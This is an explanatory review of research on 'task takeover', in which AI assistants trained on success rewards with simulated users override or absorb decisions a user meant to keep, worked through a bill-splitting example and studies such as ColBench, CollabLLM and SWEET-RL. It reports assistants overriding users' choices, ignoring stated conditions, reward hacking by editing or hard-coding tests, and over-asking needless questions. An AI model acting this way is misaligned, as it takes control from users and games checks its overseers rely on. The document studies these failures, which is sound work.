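# Task takeover by AI assistants trained to produce successful artifacts

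## Task takeover and how collaborative assistants are trained

Task takeover is a failure of collaboration in which an AI assistant, without the user's agreement, overrides decisions the user has made, or takes on decisions or work that the user had reserved or would have wanted to keep. It can happen whenever the two work on the same product, such as a program or a document. Training can contribute to it because AI labs often score an assistant on whether the finished product passes a check, and that check may not measure who made which decisions.

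### A function that passes its tests

A developer is writing a function that splits a restaurant bill. She has chosen to store every amount as a whole number of cents, as the rest of her program does, and she wants to write the rounding rule herself. If three people split $100.00, each owes 3,333 cents with one cent left over, and she has to choose who pays it. She asks an AI assistant for help with the rest of the function. The assistant writes the whole function, using decimal amounts instead of cents and charging the extra cent to the first person in the list. The function passes her tests, which check that the shares add up to the bill and that no two shares differ by more than a cent.

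The function is the *artifact*, the product of the joint work. In other tasks, the artifact might be a web page or an essay. A *user decision* is any choice about the artifact that the user has stated, built into existing work or reserved for later. Her choice of cents is a user decision, and so is the rounding rule she has not written yet. The assistant overrode her choice of cents and settled the rounding rule before she could.

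Wishes that a user never voiced are harder to identify. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied logs of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands themselves. In one of their examples, a developer asks for pagination and the agent builds infinite scrolling, but the developer had meant explicit page navigation. Someone had to choose between the two, and nothing in the log showed that the agent had chosen against the developer's wishes until she objected.

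None of this makes the bill-splitting function wrong, because takeover and error are separate faults. An assistant could have kept the cents and left a gap for the rounding rule but still got the loop wrong. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that violations of a developer's explicit constraints occurred in the same session as faulty code only 0.71 times as often as chance would predict. They drew on 16,118 episodes from session logs in which a developer visibly corrected or resisted the agent. The logs include only typed objections, so they miss developers who fixed the code by hand without commenting.

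Takeover also differs from *delegation*, in which the user knowingly hands over a decision or a piece of work. If she had written "do the whole thing, I don't care how you round", the same function would have been good service, so the output alone is not enough to tell takeover from delegation. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of the sessions collected from open-source developers. Some of those users also left the decisions to the agent. But even in these sessions, the most common type of user (36.7%) was what the study labels an "expert nitpicker", who holds to a stable goal and corrects the agent's output in detail. Such a user may make most of the choices without writing any code.

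Users also usually agree to hand over particular decisions rather than a whole session. The woman with the restaurant bill, for example, delegated the loop but kept the rounding for herself. A developer survey in *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, found that the same programmer may want strict oversight of some files or actions and much lighter oversight of others.

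*Authorship* depends on who made the choices and produced the content. *Psychological ownership* is the user's feeling that the artifact is her own. It is distinct from legal ownership, which her employer may hold no matter who wrote the code. Authorship and psychological ownership often occur together. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. Respondents attributed the difference to who had led the process. One wrote of a task that did not feel like their own, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Doing the work by hand mattered less. Only 42% were sure they could have done the task that felt like their own without AI, compared with 63% for the other task. The sample was small (52 complete responses) and leaned towards heavy users of AI, so those percentages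 are rough.

A loss of ownership doesn't always mean takeover, though. Many of the tasks that people in that survey didn't feel were their own were routine emails and formatting they had handed over on purpose. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), an experiment with 176 writers, psychological ownership fell by about 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale when people wrote with AI suggestions, even though the suggestions appeared only on demand, one sentence at a time. Quality ratings stayed broadly similar, so scoring the finished text would not have revealed the change. The order of work may also matter. One participant in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a writing aid for mental health peer support, felt like the editor of the AI's work and thought it would have gone better if the person wrote first and the AI edited.

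### How a conversation becomes a training signal

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. After the model has learned from a large body of text, labs adjust those probabilities further. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, sorts the methods into three. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning raises the probability of answers that score well under a second model, which is trained on people's comparisons of answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the second model with a program, such as a unit test that runs the code.

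In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. For an assistant that works with people, one attempt, or *episode*, can be an entire conversation. Real people are too slow and expensive to hold millions of conversations, so labs use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) defines the simulator as a function from the conversation so far to a probability distribution over the user's next message. Its simulator is a model prompted to role-play a person with a goal that the assistant cannot see.

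*MIMESIS* (2026) sets out the usual loop. The researchers freeze the simulator, sample a group of complete conversations on the same task, and compare their rewards within the group. Suppose the assistant goes through the bill-splitting conversation eight times and three of the final functions pass. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each conversation *i*:

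*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation

A passing conversation gets about +1.29 and a failing one about −0.77. The simplest version of the algorithm applies that number to every reply in the conversation, so a reply that replaced cents with decimals also gets +1.29 if the function eventually passed.

This is a *terminal success reward*, a single training score given at the end of the conversation for the quality of the final artifact. Wu and colleagues write the success part of their reward as *S*(Extract(*t*), *y*), where Extract pulls the final solution out of conversation *t* and *S* scores it against a reference solution *y*. Their full reward also includes terms for brevity and for how interactive the conversation was. ColBench, a benchmark of joint programming and web design, also scores the final artifact.

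The alternative is to reward each turn, which is attractive for collaboration because it can credit a single reply. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) examines a maths-tutoring conversation in which its method learned to give the highest reward to the assistant's first reply, when there was ambiguity to resolve. A terminal reward cannot directly single out that reply. But per-turn rewards are hard to design. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent against a simulated user and found that naively designed per-turn rewards cut its performance by up to 14 percentage points.

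Model developers like checkable outcomes in large part because grading them takes little human labor. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives an unusually full account of how a lab trained a current model, describes a reinforcement learning run of more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. That is about forty a second, too many for any panel of people to grade. The company did want human judgment of the model's conversational manner, so it collected new labels every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair of answers.

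Checks are also harder to game than judgments of style. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes *reward hacking* as a model raising its trained reward while the true objective suffers. This happened in Reflection AI's first attempt at training on preferences, where scores on internal comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the reward model. A model can also game tests by editing them or hard-coding the expected outputs, so the company had a second model read every passing software solution and set the score to zero where it found cheating. That second model looked for cheating, not for whether the solution followed a developer's preference for whole cents.

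### Whether assistants take over, and what would cause it

Whether assistants take over tasks, in the sense of the bill-splitting case, is a separate question from whether the terminal success reward causes any takeover.

Logs, experiments or surveys can provide evidence on the first question if they capture what the user wanted as well as what the assistant did. Counting how often the assistant involves the person is not enough. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) describes an assistant as choosing at each step between acting alone, directing the person to act, and handing over the decision. In the game it used, no model ever handed over an opening move without attaching a recommendation. Recommending a move is far from overriding the person, but it does mean that an assistant can involve someone without leaving the choice to her.

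The second question is harder, because at least four other things could produce the same complete function.

*Imitation of finished examples.* Example programs are mostly whole programs. A model that copies them learns to carry on to the end, and has little occasion to learn to stop where somebody else wants to write the next line. Later reinforcement learning need not remove the habit. Reflection AI models the spread of a behaviour during training with the approximation

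d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*κη* · *g* · *π*(1 − *π*)

where *π* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, *L* is its log-odds (the logarithm of *π*/(1 − *π*)), *κη* is a constant for the learning speed, and *g* is how far the behaviour's rewards sit above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. If *g* is positive the behaviour spreads, and if *g* is zero it stays at whatever level imitation left it. So an assistant that takes over in 30% of attempts before success training, on tasks where takeover makes no difference to passing, should still do so in about 30% afterwards. Finding takeover in a success-trained assistant would then say nothing against the success reward. The equation is an approximation from one company's runs, but a companion formula with the same constant, fitted on a single run, predicted reward gains across 318 runs fairly well (a correlation of 0.79).

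*Single-turn preference training.* Wu and colleagues argue that standard preference training rewards the immediate reply, which weakens the incentive to ask what the user wants. Reflection AI, for example, cut each conversation in its preference training down to the user's first message, and it penalized both unnecessary follow-up questions and clarifying instead of answering. An assistant that stopped to ask about the spare cent might well score lower under this training. But the company added the penalties because other training had made the model consult the user too much. That training used whole conversations in which a simulated user held back information and the assistant had to ask for it, and the model then began to ask needless questions in other tasks.

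*Product design.* The product an assistant runs in determines when it must pause. According to *Hedwig*, current coding agents often get their oversight from the software around the model, which, for example, asks for approval whenever the agent needs to run a terminal command. This protects the developer's machine but not her rounding rule. The same model might have kept the cents in a product that asked before changing a data type.

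*Users' own wishes.* It is unclear whether people mostly want the whole job done. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude and found that users asked for the entire output at once in 41% of them. But it classed 72% of conversations as led by the human, and only 18.2% as ones where the AI acted alone or nearly so. People may be asking for a complete draft and then reworking it. Given these findings, a request for a complete function is weak evidence that the user has given up her say over what goes into it. Wishes also differ between people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, the autonomy people gave their agents depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work, and developers stepped in mostly to correct a misunderstood task.

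Several of these causes may act at once. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on terminal success and another on something else, using the same tasks with known user decisions, and count the decisions each copy overrides before and after training. Observational studies cannot do this. Tang and colleagues found that constraint violations grew as a share of all episodes while faulty code shrank. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that current reward signals may favour correct code over adherence to what the developer specified, but their logs contain no information about the agents' training.

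Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, object more broadly to judging agents by one-shot results. They describe a data analyst who receives a full report with hundreds of lines of code, cannot digest it, and so misses the wrong assumptions in it. Their criticism covers how agents are built as well as how they are evaluated, but it doesn't establish which part of training is responsible.

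*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct statement of the thesis that training causes task takeover. It says current training methods "often encourage agents to complete tasks on their own" when the agents should cede control at important decisions. The paper proposes a method, Empower, that trains an assistant to stop where the user's next step becomes hard to predict. Its thesis is broader than a claim about success rewards. Ellis and colleagues blame both the imitation of human experts and reinforcement learning on an *inferred* reward, which is a guess at what the person wants. A reward based on unit tests doesn't depend on such a guess. The experiments compare Empower with untrained models and with models trained to imitate, but not with an assistant trained on terminal success, so even a clear win for Empower would leave the effect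 of that reward unmeasured.

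## What a reward for the finished artifact does and does not pay for

An assistant trained only on whether the final artifact succeeds gains from involving the user only when doing so makes success more likely. It can therefore have a strong incentive to ask about some of the user's decisions and no incentive to respect others. ColBench, a benchmark of joint programming and web design, is the clearest case because it was built for collaboration but still scores only the product.

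### How ColBench scores a collaboration

In the programming task, the assistant starts with a short description of a Python function, with many details left out. It then has up to 10 rounds of conversation with a user simulated by a language model. The simulated user can see a reference solution for the function and answers the assistant's questions in plain language, but it is instructed not to write code. At the end, the benchmark runs 10 hidden unit tests on the assistant's function. The reward is 1 if the function passes them all and 0 otherwise.

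Suppose the bill-splitting function were a ColBench task, and the reference charged the spare cent to the last person on the list. If the assistant asks who pays it, the simulated user can look up the answer in the reference. If the assistant charges the first person without asking, the function fails a test that splits $100.00 three ways, and the whole conversation gets no reward, just as it would if the function did not run.

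Near misses seem to be common. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on ColBench with a method that adds a reward for informative exchanges. Their best model passed 55.3% of the individual tests but completed 43.9% of the tasks. GPT-4.1, which they did not train, showed a similar gap (52.9% and 40.3%).

The woman with the restaurant bill wanted to write the rounding rule herself. She couldn't do that on ColBench, where the user may not write code and the assistant therefore writes all of every function that passes. The ban is useful because a simulated user who can see the reference solution could otherwise paste it into the conversation. But it also prevents the user from being an author in the sense of producing the content, which is one of the two senses of authorship.

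The other sense, making the choices, applies in a reduced form. The reference fixes every choice before the conversation starts, so the simulated user has no decisions left to make or save for later. An assistant that left a gap for the rounding rule would fail the tests, so training on ColBench cannot teach it when to stop and let someone else write.

In the web design task, the assistant writes a page and the simulated user compares it with a reference page. The score is the similarity between images of the two pages. This is less strict than the unit tests, because a header in the wrong color lowers the score without reducing it to zero. The score also covers only what is visible. A designer may want the layout built in a particular way so that her colleagues can maintain it, but two pages that look the same get the same score however the assistant built them.

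### Indifference to who decided

The training objective for a terminal success reward can be written as

*J*(*π*) = E[*R*(Extract(*t*))]

where *π* is the assistant, *R* scores the artifact extracted from conversation *t*, and E is the average over the conversations the assistant might have. The conversation affects the score only through the artifact. Suppose two conversations end in the same function. In one, the woman chose to use cents and dictated the rounding rule. In the other, the assistant chose both without asking and happened to match her. Both conversations get the same reward.

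The objective also rewards all passing artifacts equally. A version in decimals and a version in cents would both pass the woman's own tests, although she had decided on cents.

This is a special case of an older argument. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that an objective focused on one aspect of an environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". It also argues that side effects can be expected to be harmful on average, because the existing state of things may reflect what people prefer. This reasoning applies well to existing code, which records many of the developer's past choices, so an arbitrary change to it is more likely to go against her wishes than to serve them.

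If all the conversations in a group get the same score during training, every advantage is zero, so the assistant learns nothing from their outcomes, including about whether to consult the user. Kong and colleagues found that this happened in about a third of the groups on ColBench early in training (31.3% for one base model and 34.5% for another).

Some researchers see it as a strength that a reward for the outcome ignores how the agent got there. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained customer-service agents against customers simulated by GPT-4o. The reward was 1 if the agent fulfilled the task while following its instructions and 0 otherwise. They argue that this design doesn't penalize an agent for taking an unusual route to the right outcome, and that it leaves less room for reward hacking, because an agent gets no reward for well-formatted tool calls that solve nothing.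 They also argue that more complicated rewards can discourage trial and error, while a reward for the outcome alone encourages bolder exploration. With some supervised training first, their largest model improved from 50.2% to 67.3% on the retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations.

Rewarding the outcome is a sensible way to train an agent to handle refunds, because many different conversations can lead to the correct refund and few customers care which one they had. But the tasks that Zhao and colleagues trained on originally also gave no reward if the agent failed to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. They dropped this requirement because they found that it interfered with learning to use the tools correctly, though customers might care about being told those facts. After that, telling the customer something was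 rewarded only if it helped to complete the task.

During training, Zhao and colleagues' agents also used a tool that transfers the customer to a human employee less and less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training reduced the agents' reliance on tools that contribute little to completing the task. The decline is weak evidence that training discouraged handing work to people, because calls to a calculator and a thinking tool fell too, and an agent that can solve more tasks has fewer to hand over.

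A more direct test is to train on success alone and measure something the success score leaves out. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, using a 36-billion-parameter model on two tasks, web research and finding the functions in a codebase that need to change. The simulated users had preferences about the interaction, for example that the agent should ask questions only at the beginning. On the code task, the success score rose by 18.2 points while the preference-following score fell by 11.6. On web research, success rose by 7.3 points and preference-following fell by 16.6.

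If the reward had not depended on whether the agents followed those preferences, and nothing else had changed, the agents should have kept following them about as often as before. It seems that either something made ignoring them advantageous, or the agents came to follow them less often as a by-product of other changes. The preferences concerned how the agent communicates, not who decides what goes into the artifact, so the result bears only indirectly on task takeover.

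### What tips the balance

If a reward doesn't depend on who does the work, it neither encourages nor discourages takeover, so a small advantage from taking over can be enough to lead an assistant to do it. Such an advantage could come from at least three sources.

A user may be less reliable than the assistant. If the woman is slightly more likely than the assistant to introduce a bug, leaving the rounding rule to her lowers the chance of passing. A user's answers can also be unreliable. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this by replacing sentences in a simulated customer's replies with the word "inaudible". Replacing each sentence with probability 0.4 lowered the τ²-bench success rate of an agent trained with clear-speaking customers from 53.9% to 41.2%.

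On a second benchmark, which consisted of booking tasks, Bao and colleagues told the agent that the customer's replies might be incomplete. The agent then asked for missing information five times as often after a masked reply, but its success changed by less than two points. A single request at the right moment recovered far more than asking every time something was missing. So when a user is hard to understand, a success reward may give an assistant little reason to ask more, unless it can also learn when to ask. The experiment varied what the agent heard, not how competent the customer was, so its results apply to asking questions rather than to leaving work to the user.

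A second source of advantage is a penalty per turn or per token. Developers add these penalties because long conversations are expensive and can annoy people. nano-verl's *Recipe* for COLLABLLM, a set of training settings from a software library, gives accuracy a weight of 1 and the amount of tokens a weight of −0.0001. If that amount is a plain count, an extra thousand tokens cancel a tenth of the reward for a correct solution. The same settings also give interactivity a weight of 1, which has the opposite effect. Bao and colleagues discount later successes in the part of their training method that credits single turns. They multiply the value of a success by 0.95 for each further turn it takes, so a success two turns later is worth about 0.90.

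Sun and colleagues penalize questions according to the effort they demand from the user. In their full reward, a question carries no penalty if the user's original, precise request contains the answer. The penalty is 0.1 if the user has to think about the question and then can't answer, and 0.5 if answering takes extra work, such as reading through code. This is meant to spare the user effort, but it does not distinguish chores from work the user wants to keep. The woman wanted to work out the rounding rule herself, and an assistant that asked her for it before she had done so would risk the larger penalty.

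Some evidence suggests that training can shorten conversations too much. Kong and colleagues compared their method with UserRL, an earlier method that adjusts rewards for length. On ColBench and a set of other interactive tasks, assistants trained with UserRL used fewer turns and shorter replies from the start of training, and often committed to an action before they had enough information. The comparison doesn't show that the length adjustment caused this. Zhao and colleagues capped conversations at 30 turns but describe no penalty for each turn. In their experiment, the number of turns instead rose early in training and then settled at about 21 to 23, though that count may include exchanges with the database as well as with the customer.

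The third source is a simulated user that never objects. A real developer who finds decimals in a program that uses cents might complain, undo the change or stop using the assistant. If the simulated user lets it pass, the assistant faces none of these consequences for overriding her choice. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play the customer in an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to "quietly pivot rather than push back".

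A simulated user who never objects is an idealization, though, and some newer simulators object more than people do. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and asked simulators to write the user's next message. Among users who replied, real people pushed back after 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements. One GPT-based simulator pushed back at the same rate, 27.1%, after both. Its pushback depended much more on whether the assistant was right than on whether the assistant had challenged the user. After challenges, it pushed back 21.1% of the time when a judge model rated the assistant's position correct, and 48.8% when the judge rated it incorrect. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude simulators responded to challenges more like real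 users.

A simulator that objects mainly to errors could be a poor stand-in for the woman with the restaurant bill. She would object to storing money as decimals because she had already decided against it, even though the function passes its tests and the choice isn't an error. Huang studied stated positions in general conversation, not design choices in code, so we can only guess whether these simulators would accept the decimals.

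Better simulators alone would also not be enough. The choice of simulator affects what an assistant learns. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained with a more human-like simulator did better than one trained on single replies, while the best assistant trained with a role-playing simulator did worse. But under a terminal success reward, an objection affects the reward only if it changes whether the final artifact passes. In ColBench, a simulated user could object in all 10 rounds of a conversation and the reward would still be 1 if the function passed.

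### Three ways to write the bill-splitting function

For example, suppose the assistant can write the whole function at once, ask one question and then write all of it, or ask the question and then leave the rounding rule to the user. Suppose also that each extra turn reduces the reward by 0.05.

| Strategy | Chance of passing | Extra turns | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write everything at once | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
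| Ask, then write everything | 0.85 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Ask, then leave the rounding rule to the user | 0.80 | 2 | 0.70 |

The assistant earns the highest reward by asking the question and then writing everything itself. Asking raises the chance of passing by 0.25 and reduces the reward by only 0.05. Leaving the rounding rule to the user lowers the chance of passing by 0.05, because she makes slightly more mistakes than the assistant, and the extra turn reduces the reward by another 0.05.

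Either disadvantage alone would be enough to make asking and then writing everything score higher than leaving the rounding rule to the user. With no penalty per turn, the scores would be 0.85 and 0.80. If she were as reliable as the assistant but turns still carried a penalty, they would be 0.80 and 0.75. The two options would earn equal reward only if she were as reliable and turns carried no penalty.

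Suppose the assistant starts out using each strategy a third of the time, so the average value is 0.70. Asking and then writing everything is above average, so it becomes more common, while writing everything at once is below average and becomes less common. Leaving the rule to the user is exactly average, so its frequency doesn't change at first. But as the best strategy becomes more common, the average rises towards 0.80, and leaving the rule to the user falls below it and starts to disappear. A researcher who looked only early in training could miss this coming decline, because the assistant would be asking more questions and still leaving the rule to the user as often as before.

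Now suppose a stronger model can guess what the user wants and pass 82% of the time without asking. If asking raises its pass rate to only 85%, the gain of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.05 deduction for asking, so the model averages 0.80 by asking and 0.82 by guessing. Asking would still be worthwhile if it raised the pass rate to 95%. But when the gain is smaller than the deduction, the assistant will score higher by guessing, and its failures will tend to fall on users whose choices are unusual.

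Sun and colleagues' measure of user effort has a similar gap. It counts a conversation as high-effort if the agent gives a wrong solution to a vague request without asking a question, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake. It does not penalize the agent for guessing correctly without asking.

The question in the table is valuable because the tests check the choice it asks about. Suppose the assistant asked instead whether to store amounts as cents or decimals, and the tests accepted both. The answer would not change the chance of passing, so asking and then writing everything would be worth 0.55, less than writing everything without asking. A success reward can therefore teach an assistant to ask about choices that the tests check, but it gives the assistant no reason to ask about other choices or to leave work to the user, so the assistant might ask many good questions and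 still take over the task.

The numbers are made up, so they show only which way the reward would push under these conditions, not how often trained assistants behave like this.

### How far tests can protect the user

The best counterargument is that tests often encode the user's choices, so rewarding success strongly discourages the assistant from overriding them. If a test checks that the last person pays the spare cent, an assistant that overrides this choice gets no reward. The assistant can't reliably pass such a test without finding out what the user wants.

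Kong and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the user has one of *M* equally likely intentions, and the assistant is rewarded only if it identifies the right one. To succeed with probability at least 1 − *δ*, what it learns from feedback must add up to at least

log *M* − *h*(*δ*) − *δ* log(*M* − 1)

where *h*(*δ*) is the uncertainty, or entropy, of an event with probability *δ*. Suppose there are four equally likely rounding rules. An assistant that guesses will be right 25% of the time, and for that the formula gives zero. To be right 85% of the time, it needs about 1.15 bits of information. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, so one such question is not enough, but an open question could be.

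Experiments also suggest that information from users can help a lot. When Sun and colleagues made the requests in the code task vague, an agent trained only on success, without any interaction, scored 44.1. An agent that could ask the user questions scored 64.5, although it was also trained on the study's full reward and not just on success. As Kong and colleagues' assistants trained, the valuable exchanges became concentrated in the first few turns, which suggests that the assistants were learning to clarify before acting.

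The same argument applies to users who improve the artifact by working on it. Suppose the woman knows how her company's accounts treat spare cents, and leaving the rule to her raises the chance of passing to 0.93. That strategy is then worth 0.83 after the penalty for two turns. It beats asking and then writing everything whenever the chance of passing is above 0.90. So a success reward can favor handing work to an expert, as long as the training environment lets the expert do some of it, which ColBench's programming task doesn't.

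I think this argument is right about choices that the tests check, and it shows that "success rewards cause takeover" is too simple. If the woman cares about using cents, she can add a test that rejects decimals. But nobody can write a test for a choice they don't know about, and she hadn't yet decided on a rounding rule. Final checks can also miss much of what users care about. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to rate qualities such as the conversation's efficiency and whether they would use the agent again, and found that the benchmark's pass-or-fail reward was largely unrelated to the quality people perceived.

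Her wish to write the rule herself is even harder to protect, because the same code gets the same result on any test of the finished artifact whether she or the assistant typed it. Protecting that wish would require evaluating how the artifact was made, such as with a preservation term, which is a part of the reward function that rewards keeping the user's decisions or existing work.

The protection for expert users also gets weaker as assistants improve. In the example, the woman keeps the rounding rule only if her involvement raises the chance of passing by more than the penalty for a turn. If the assistant could pass 97% of the time by asking and then writing everything, she would have to raise that to more than 102%, which is impossible. The reward would then never favor leaving the work to the user, however skilled she was.

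## Results of training assistants with simulated users

Training with simulated users has made some assistants ask more questions and others ask almost none, depending on what the reward included and how the simulated user behaved. The experiments below measured the finished artifact, the length of the conversation and how much people liked it. None counted the user decisions that an assistant overrode, so their evidence on task takeover is indirect.

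### SWEET-RL and the critic that sees the answer

A reward based only on final success gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who introduced ColBench in *SWEET-RL*, tried to credit each reply separately by training a *critic*, a second model that scores the assistant's replies. The critic, unlike the assistant, has access to the reference solution. If the reference charges the spare cent to the last person, the critic can score "who pays the spare cent?" as a useful question before the user answers it.

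The critic learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one of which earned a higher final reward. It scores a reply *a*, given the conversation so far *o* and the reference *c*, as

*A*(*o*, *a*, *c*) = (1/*L*) Σ log [*π*_critic(token | *o*, *c*) / *π*_original(token | *o*, *c*)]

where the sum runs over the reply's *L* tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it, and *π*_original is a frozen copy of the critic from before its training. A reply scores well if training has made the critic find it more likely. The training raises the total score of the replies in the better conversation relative to those in the worse one. Then, for each turn, the assistant writes 16 candidate replies and the critic ranks them. A final round of training makes replies from the top half more likely and replies from the bottom half less likely.

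The method assigns credit more precisely, but unit tests still determine what counts as good. On programming tasks, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 22.4% to 40.4%, level with GPT-4o. Training that compared whole conversations without a critic reached 34.4%, so the critic added 6 points. When the critic couldn't see the reference, the completion rate was only 31.2%.

Zhou and colleagues give example conversations, rather than a count, as evidence of whether the assistant's questions changed. They say the trained assistant learned to go back and forth with the user before answering. Some of its questions are due to the prompt, which instructs it to ask for clarification.

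One of their examples also makes the trained assistant look worse than their description does. The task was to write a function that decides whether a government should recognize a tribe. The untrained assistant asked two rounds of questions and learned that at least 25% of the population must have the required ancestry, although its function was still wrong. The trained assistant asked questions for longer but never got the figure. It then submitted a function with no ancestry condition, though the simulated user had brought up the condition repeatedly. This is a single conversation, but it shows that an assistant can ask more questions and still leave out what the user asked for.

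### CollabLLM and the reward for interaction

Wu and colleagues reward interaction directly. Their reward for a conversation *t* is

*R*(*t*) = *S*(Extract(*t*), *y*) − min(*λ* · tokens, 1) + *I*(*t*)

The first term scores the final artifact against the reference *y*. The second is a penalty for the tokens the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. The third, *I*, is a language model judge's rating of interactivity from 0 to 1. For code, *λ* is 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens.

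With these weights, a conversation that produces failing code can earn a higher reward than one that produces working code. If the bill-splitting function fails after a 400-token conversation that the judge rates as perfectly interactive, the reward is 0 − 0.2 + 1 = 0.8. If it passes after 1,200 tokens with an interactivity rating of 0.3, the reward is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7.

Wu and colleagues score a reply by continuing the conversation from it with the simulated user three times, for up to two further turns each, and averaging the rewards. A question earns no reward for the artifact when the assistant asks it, but this method can reward the question if it leads to a better artifact.

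They trained Llama-3.1-8B with several algorithms. The table shows two of them: PPO, which adjusts the model according to the reward, and online DPO, which trains it on pairs of better and worse replies.

| Assistant | Document similarity | Document interactivity | Code pass rate | Code interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 46 | 9.3 | 22 |
| Untrained, prompted to be proactive | 35.0 | 62 | 11.0 | 34 |
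| PPO | 38.5 | 78 | 14.0 | 41 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92 | 13.0 | 52 |

Interactivity rose far more than artifact quality. The most interactive assistant was not the most successful one, which one would expect when the reward counts interactivity separately.

The judge gives its top rating to an assistant that is very engaging, asks all the relevant questions and clearly addresses the user's needs. Because the rating doesn't depend on who made the choices, an assistant could ask the woman with the restaurant bill about currencies, error messages and tips, then write her rounding rule for her, and still earn the top rating.

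The similarity score has a different problem. It measures how many short word sequences the document shares with a Medium article, which the simulated user receives as a description of a satisfactory document. The assistant does the writing, so the reward favors reproducing a text the user never wrote. If the user changed their mind halfway through or insisted on including their own paragraph, the score would probably fall.

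Wu and colleagues also varied the reward on the document task. Rewards that looked one to three turns ahead produced better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity than rewards for the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward included all three terms. One of the immediate rewards covered only the task score, but it scored each reply by itself and gave no credit for asking a question, so it was not a terminal success reward. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of looking ahead than about the effect of rewarding success.

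One coding example comes close to takeover. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and common words, without asking. The user corrected it, but the final function was still wrong. The trained assistant asked about such choices first. A language model rated the two opening replies for helpfulness and gave a higher score to the one with the unrequested steps, because it looked more complete. In this case, the model was already deciding for the user before any training on success, and a reward for immediate helpfulness would have reinforced that behavior.

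The clearest data on how often the assistant asks for clarification come from a different task, answering questions about short stories. After training on code, the assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on about 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. It became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it also asked for clarification more often when it didn't need to.

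### What 201 writers rated

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model prompted to be proactive, or the trained model. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. One participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of". Another complained that the untrained model had agreed with nearly everything.

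Unlike most results in this literature, these gains were measured with real people. The participants rated how well the assistant understood and helped them, and how good the document was. Those ratings don't show whose choices went into the document, because a writer can be very satisfied with one whose main ideas came from the assistant.

Before the conversation, each participant in the study answered at least six planning questions in notes that the assistant couldn't see. Comparing those notes with the finished documents would have given a rough measure of how much of each participant's plan remained. But participants were told not to worry if the conversation "takes a different direction than what you initially planned".

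### Rewarding an assistant for holding back

Language models do worse when a user reveals a problem over several messages than when the same information arrives at once. They tend to answer too early and then build on their own wrong guesses. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how many vines Steve needs to grow his cherry tomatoes. The user has not given any figures yet, so the model assumes ten plants and answers "10".

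The paper argues that rewarding only accuracy encourages task takeover, because the assistant can earn a reward only by attempting a full solution. In the paper's set-up, only the last answer counts, so an early attempt earns nothing by itself. The argument still holds if the assistant can't tell which message will be the last, because it then benefits from including an answer in every message.

Their remedy is to withhold part of the problem in some training conversations and reward the assistant for abstaining. In those conversations, the assistant receives a reward of 1 if its last reply contains "Abstain" and 0 otherwise. In the rest, it receives 1 for a correct answer. Training starts with complete problems in one message and moves to problems spread over two, three and finally five messages as the assistant improves.

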